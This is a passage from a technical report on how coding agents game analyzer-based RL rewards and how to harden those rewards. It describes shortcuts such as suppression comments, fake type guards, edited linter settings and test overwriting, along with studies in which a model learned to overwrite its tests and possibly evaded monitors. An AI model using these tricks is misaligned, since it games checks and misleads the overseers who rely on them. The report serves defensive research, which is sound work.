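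The mypy experiment by Yao and colleagues, described earlier, seems to show this happening. Before training, passing mypy looked like a useful sign of correct code, since about 71% of the 3B model's warning-free solutions passed all the tests, compared with about 47% of its other solutions (both calculated from the paper's rounded percentages). After training with mypy as the only reward, 94% of the model's solutions were free of warnings, but only about 47% of those passed the tests.

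## Ways to make suppression stop paying, and what has been tested

Developers who reward an agent based on an analyzer's output can choose how to run the analyzer and what to count. Each measure below stops one shortcut from raising the reward, but most leave another one available.

### Ignoring the agent's directives and settings

The most direct defense is to switch off suppression comments when computing the score. The comments stay in the code and still work for the project's developers, but they no longer earn the agent anything. Several tools have an option for this:

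| Analyzer | Option | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flake8 | `--disable-noqa` | ignores `# noqa` on single lines and `# flake8: noqa` for whole files |
| Ruff | `--ignore-noqa` | ignores `# noqa` comments |
| ESLint | `--no-inline-config` | ignores all comments that change rules or settings |
| Salesforce Code Analyzer | `--no-suppressions` | ignores the tool's suppression markers |

For mypy and the TypeScript compiler, the scoring program can delete the directives from a copy of the code and check that copy.

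These options may not catch every suppression. Besides `noqa`, Astral now documents `# ruff: ignore[F401]` for a statement, `# ruff: disable[F401]` for a block and `# ruff: file-ignore[F401]` for a file. Ruff's help text for `--ignore-noqa` mentions only `# noqa`, so a team should test the option before relying on it, for example by hiding a known warning behind each kind of comment. Flake8 plugins can cause a similar problem. The documentation for *flake8-noqa 1.5.0*, a plugin that checks `noqa` comments, warns that some other plugins process these comments themselves and never pass the violation to Flake8, so Flake8's own option may not reveal it.

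According to ESLint's *Command Line Interface Reference*, the option also ignores `/* global */` comments, which mark a variable as coming from another script. Legitimate code can then trigger undefined-variable warnings unless the team declares those variables in the settings.

An agent can also hide errors by changing the linter's settings. Flake8's *Selecting and Ignoring Violations* recommends excluding a bad file through the settings rather than with a comment, but `--disable-noqa` only restores errors in files that use the comment. The scorer should therefore take its settings from a copy that the agent can't edit. ESLint allows this with `--config`, which names a file to use instead of the project's own. In Ruff, a folder's own settings file takes priority over inherited ones, so an agent could override the original settings by adding a file in a subfolder. Restoring the original settings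 files and deleting any new ones before scoring prevents this.

With these precautions, suppression comments and edited settings no longer raise the agent's reward. The agent can still raise it with vaguer types, deleted features and padding, and it now loses points for every false alarm in its code.

### Reporting unused and malformed directives

A check for unused directives penalizes an agent for putting `# noqa` on every line as a precaution, because most of those lines have no warning to suppress. It also removes the kind of leftover comments that later suppressed new warnings in the Python projects Hu and colleagues studied.

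ESLint's `--report-unused-disable-directives-severity error` option turns its default warnings about unused disable comments into errors. Ruff's rule RUF100 skips codes Ruff doesn't recognize, since they may belong to another tool, according to Astral's *unused-noqa (RUF100)*. Another rule, `invalid-rule-code`, reports those codes. Ruff's RUF104 reports any `disable` comment that has no matching `enable` and so silences its rule for the rest of the block. SonarSource lists a Python rule, S7632, for malformed `NOSONAR` and `noqa` comments.

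Ruff's automatic removal of unused `noqa` comments can bring back a suppressed Pylint warning. If a line ends in `# noqa: N802, pylint: disable=invalid-name`, Ruff may delete the whole comment, including the Pylint suppression. Putting a second `#` before `pylint` prevents this.

A comment that hides a live fault still passes these checks, and so does ESLint's `/* eslint no-alert: "off" */`. ESLint can report unused configuration comments, but it counts them as unused only if they repeat the existing settings. A scorer also needs to run these checks separately, because an analyzer must process a directive to detect whether it silences anything.

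### Rules against `any`, casts and `ts-ignore`

Loosened types don't show up in a type-error count, so a scorer has to check for them directly. The typescript-eslint rule set has separate rules against explicit `any`, `ts-ignore` and similar comments, and the exclamation mark that asserts a value exists. In Python, mypy's `--disallow-any-explicit` option reports explicit uses of `Any`.

Banning only the word `any` leaves the two-step cast through `unknown` available. An agent can also write a function that claims to check a type:

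```ts
function isPerson(x: unknown): x is Person {
  return true;
}
```

TypeScript accepts this function and treats any value that passes through it as a `Person`. The function contains no `any`, cast or directive, so a rule that searches for those would miss it.

For Python, a broader measure is the number of expressions whose type is `Any`, which mypy can report. This count would expose the `order: Any` shortcut in `invoice_total`, which turns most of the function's expressions into `Any`. It would still miss a type that is precise but false. If an agent casts a dictionary to `Order`, mypy will check the rest of the function against the wrong type.

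A complete ban can also be too strict, because programs that use an untyped library or read outside data may need `Any` in a few places. Counting only the uses that a change adds is less severe. Removing old uses shouldn't automatically cancel out new ones, though, because the new ones may be in more important code.

### Charging only for new warnings

If a repository already has 300 warnings, a score based on the total mostly reflects other people's work. The scorer can instead run the analyzer before and after the agent's change and penalize only new warnings. Both runs must treat suppression directives the same way. If only the second run ignores them, every warning that developers had already suppressed will be counted as new.

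ESLint's baseline file can serve for this comparison if the scorer creates it before the agent starts. The scorer can use `--suppressions-location` to keep the file where the agent can't access it. The agent then can't prune the entries for violations it has fixed, so the scorer also needs `--pass-on-unpruned-suppressions`, which stops ESLint from failing because of those leftover entries.

Because the baseline stores only counts, it still misses a new violation that replaces an old one. Matching each warning by its rule and the text of the flagged code would catch the swap, but an old warning would then look new if the agent edited the flagged line for an unrelated reason. Matching by line number doesn't work because adding a line at the top of a file changes the number of every line below it.

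Comparing before and after can also charge an agent for old errors that mypy reports only once the agent has added type annotations.

The reward designer must also decide whether to give points for removing old warnings. Without those points, the agent has no reason to clean up, but it can collect them by deleting the code that triggered the warnings.

### Suppression budgets

The measures so far make no allowance for false positives. A budget does, by allowing a limited number of suppressions and penalizing the rest. Salesforce's analyzer, for example, accepts a cap in its settings file and reports any violations beyond it as usual. A cap of 0 turns the suppression off, and `null` removes the cap. The cap and the written reason are both optional, so an agent that can edit the file could suppress all rules in a folder without either. The caps also apply only to entries in the settings file,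 and suppression markers in the code use a separate syntax that has no limit.

A training reward that allowed five suppressions without penalty would encourage an agent to use all five, whether or not the warnings were false. Setting different limits for different rules would reduce the damage. Astral advises developers to fix warnings in Ruff's "correctness" category and think twice before suppressing one, but to feel comfortable suppressing warnings in less severe categories. A reward could follow this advice by penalizing every suppression of a correctness rule and allowing a few suppressions of other rules without penalty.

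A different approach is to demand a reason for each suppression. thailint's *Lazy Ignores Linter* describes a tool made specifically to stop AI assistants from silencing linters. It searches Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files for directives, including `noqa`, `type: ignore`, `eslint-disable` and `ts-ignore`. Each one must match an entry in a comment at the top of the file:

```python
"""
Purpose: Order processing

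Suppressions:
    - PLR0912: State machine needs a branch for every order status
"""
```

The tool reports directives without an entry and entries without a directive. It also reports some skipped tests that have no stated reason. It doesn't check for `any` or casts, and by default it excludes the `tests` folder.

thailint's error message says that a suppression needs human approval, but the documented check only compares rule names. An agent can write the entry itself, and the error message includes a template for it. Once a file has an entry for PLR0912, the same entry also matches every later `# noqa: PLR0912` in that file. Teams could enforce the approval by requiring a person to review any change to these entries. During training, an agent may produce thousands of attempts an hour with nobody available to approve them, so a program or another model would have to judge the reasons.

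### Complexity measures that ignore function boundaries

To measure complexity, a scorer can count the total number of decisions in the program, which extracting functions doesn't change. It can also inline helpers that have only one caller before calculating the erosion index, as Chapados and colleagues did in their audit. Under either measure, splitting the order-import function into four parts does not increase the reward.

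An agent can lower the total by leaving out features or error handling, or by moving logic into a lookup table. The total also doesn't reward a split that makes the code easier to read or test.

An agent could defeat the inlining method by adding an unused function that calls each helper again, so that every helper has two callers and stays separate. The index would fall from 1 to 0 as before, and the program would be slightly longer. Chapados and colleagues' agents had no reason to try this, since they didn't see the audited index. Removing unreachable functions before inlining would stop this version, but the agent could put the extra calls in code that runs and ignore their results.

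### A worked example

Suppose an agent's change triggers three new warnings:

- **A false positive:** Ruff reports `import exporters.pdf` as unused, although the import makes PDF export available.
- **A real bug:** mypy reports the faulty addition in the `wrap` function.
- **A style warning:** Ruff reports a line that is too long.

The project's tests cover neither PDF export nor `wrap`, so they pass whatever the agent does here. Passing them adds 1 point, and each warning the scorer counts subtracts 0.1. The naive reward counts the warnings in the analyzers' normal output. The hardened reward ignores directives. The reward in the last column also ignores them, but allows one suppression without a penalty if the comment names a rule, covers one line and gives a reason.

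| What the agent does | Naive | Hardened | Hardened, one free suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| leaves all three warnings | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| suppresses all three | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| suppresses the false positive, fixes the rest | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| deletes the import, fixes the rest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| deletes the import, suppresses the bug, fixes the style | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The naive reward gives the third row, which is the correct response, the same score as suppressing everything. The hardened reward scores the two differently, but it deducts 0.1 points from the correct agent, which now ranks below the agent that removed PDF export. In a GRPO group with two correct attempts and two that deleted the import, the correct attempts get an advantage of −1 and the other two get +1. Training would then teach the model to delete code that an analyzer wrongly flags, much as the models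 in Lunghi and colleagues' study removed a setting that their servers needed.

The free suppression restores the correct agent's full score. But it also gives a full score to the agent in the last row, which used it on the real bug and broke PDF export as well. That agent must write a reason for the suppression, so the reward's reliability depends on how well that reason is checked.

Better tests would help more than any of these changes. If a test covered PDF export, an agent that deleted the import would lose a full point. The correct agent would still lose 0.1 under the hardened reward, but so would every other attempt that keeps the import. Under GRPO, a penalty that applies equally to every attempt has no effect on training. The penalty for a false positive therefore matters mainly when the agent can avoid it by doing something harmful that the tests miss.

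### Penalties and screening when a model overwrites its tests

A scorer can also check for cheating and respond to it directly. *Steering RL Training* (2025) compares two such responses in an experiment on gamed tests. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on LeetCode programming problems. A function called `run_tests()` checked each solution, but the model could overwrite it by defining its own function with the same name. The prompt named the function but didn't say that the model could replace it.

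Before training, the model cheated or tried to in only 0.09% of its answers. It found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. By the end of training, 79% of its answers to new problems passed only its own version of the tests, and another 14% were correct but still overwrote the tests.

The researchers then added a monitor that flagged suspected cheating, and tested two ways of handling flagged attempts: a penalty, which lowered their reward, and screening, which excluded them from the training update. A perfectly accurate monitor reduced cheating to about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with screening. In both cases the model also solved more problems than one trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers.

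Screening was slightly less effective because the monitor flagged only answers that failed the real tests. Correct answers that also overwrote the tests stayed in the training data, and overwriting became more common. Similarly, if a team screened out every attempt containing a lint suppression comment, the model might still learn to use vaguer types, because the screening would not remove attempts that use them.

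The researchers also made the perfect monitor wrong on purpose. With 90% accuracy and a penalty, cheating averaged 15%, because one run learned to cheat heavily. The rewards explain how. A solution earned 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting. A cheating attempt that the monitor caught kept the 0.5, and one that it missed earned 3.5:

```
average for cheating     = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8
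honest attempt that fails                        = 0.5
```

The model got no less reward for being caught cheating than for failing honestly, so on problems it couldn't solve, cheating raised its expected reward at any catch rate below 100%. The researchers calculate that a penalty that brought the reward for caught attempts down to −0.5 would lower the average reward for cheating to −0.1. With that penalty, cheating earns less on average than failing honestly once the monitor catches more than 75% of it.

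The same calculation applies to a lint reward. If the reviewer sometimes misses a bad suppression, cancelling the points gained from the ones it catches isn't enough. An agent that is caught must end up with less than if it had left the warning visible.

Larger penalties also do more damage when the monitor wrongly flags honest code. With a 70% accurate monitor, the penalty reduced how much the model learned about programming. With equally accurate monitors, screening left test performance 2.3 percentage points higher than penalties did, but it prevented cheating less reliably. Cheating exceeded 20% in four runs with screening and one with penalties.

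Whether the model learned to cheat depended on more than the monitor's accuracy. A probe, which looks for signs of cheating in the model's internal activity, was only 80% accurate during training with the penalty, yet cheating stayed at 0%. Another monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5, was right only about half the time but caught 85–95% of the cheating. Using it as a penalty still gave some protection but impaired learning considerably. When it was used for screening, two of three runs learned to cheat.

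In the runs where the model learned to cheat, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points during training, perhaps because the model was learning to evade them. In one run, its answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and Haiku was much less accurate on long answers. In another, the code contained more comments, some of which described the code incorrectly. Each pattern appeared in only one or two runs, so neither is certain. Still, possible evasion is a concern for any lint reward that uses a model to judge the reasons given in comments, because the agent would write those comments.

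Suppression is easier to detect than this kind of cheating in one respect, because a text search can find nearly every suppression comment, although it can't tell which ones are unjustified. In Hu and colleagues' study, about a third of the reasons for suppressing a warning were that it was a false positive, so a penalty for every comment would also punish many legitimate suppressions.

Two follow-up papers extend the experiments to other kinds of cheating, but neither uses an analyzer reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* adds medical conversations in which flattering the user earns part of the reward, and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* also includes biography writing.

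### How well language models detect gaming

A language model that judges suppressions during training needs to recognize gaming in a log. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested this with TRACE, a set of 517 coding sessions, 249 of which contain no cheating. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, and three software engineers checked them.

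The best model, GPT-5.2, had a macro F1 score of 45% when it saw one session at a time and 63% when it compared sessions in groups. Macro F1 combines missed cases and false accusations, and gives equal weight to the honest and dishonest sessions. Claude Opus 4.5 accused no honest sessions when it saw them one at a time, but it missed most of the cheating. All these models date from January 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

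Comparison may also help with GRPO, which already produces several attempts at each task. If three attempts repair a type error and a fourth adds `# type: ignore`, the difference should be easy to see. But the groups in TRACE mixed sessions on different tasks, so the benchmark doesn't test this case.

TRACE covers 54 kinds of cheating, some of which resemble the shortcuts in this report:

- **Style manipulation** includes padding code with comments, blank lines and empty documentation.
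- **Type hint gaming** means adding elaborate type annotations without checking the values at run time, which is almost the opposite of replacing types with `any`.
- **Complexity gaming** mostly means writing deliberately slow or wasteful code. The definitions don't mention splitting functions to lower a complexity score.
- **Dead code insertion** adds unused code so that a program looks more complete. The same edit could raise a Pylint score.

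The list contains no suppression directives or changes to linter settings. The detectors' match rate measures whether a model that has spotted cheating also describes the right kind. It was between 0 and 0.4 in the hardest categories, which include style manipulation, and between 0.6 and 0.95 for cheating that involves tests.

The detectors often wrongly considered a session honest because the user had accepted the result, or because the agent had openly described what was wrong with its code. Openness is a good sign in an agent, but a judge with this weakness might accept a suppression of a real bug if the reason stated beside it sounded frank.

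### Measures without a test on lint rewards

Researchers have tested training-time penalties and screening on cases of overwritten tests and on a few tasks unrelated to analyzers. They have also tested language models as detectors, using written-up sessions that include some style gaming but no suppression. No published experiment appears to have used inlining in a reward.

There seems to be no published test of whether the remaining measures stop a model in training from gaming an analyzer. These measures are ignoring suppression directives, protecting settings, reporting unused suppression comments, banning `any`, penalizing only new warnings, and setting suppression budgets. The same is true of thailint, whose documentation describes the problem and the tool but reports no results. The options work as documented, so a model can't gain from `# noqa` if the scorer ignores it. But it is unknown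 whether the model would then repair more faults or move to a shortcut that is harder to find.

A variation on Yao and colleagues' mypy experiment could test whether a model repairs more type errors when `type: ignore` comments are removed before scoring. Researchers could train one model with mypy's normal output as part of the reward and another with the comments removed first. If the second model repaired no more errors than the first and used `Any` more often, it would only have switched from suppressing errors with comments to avoiding them with `Any`.
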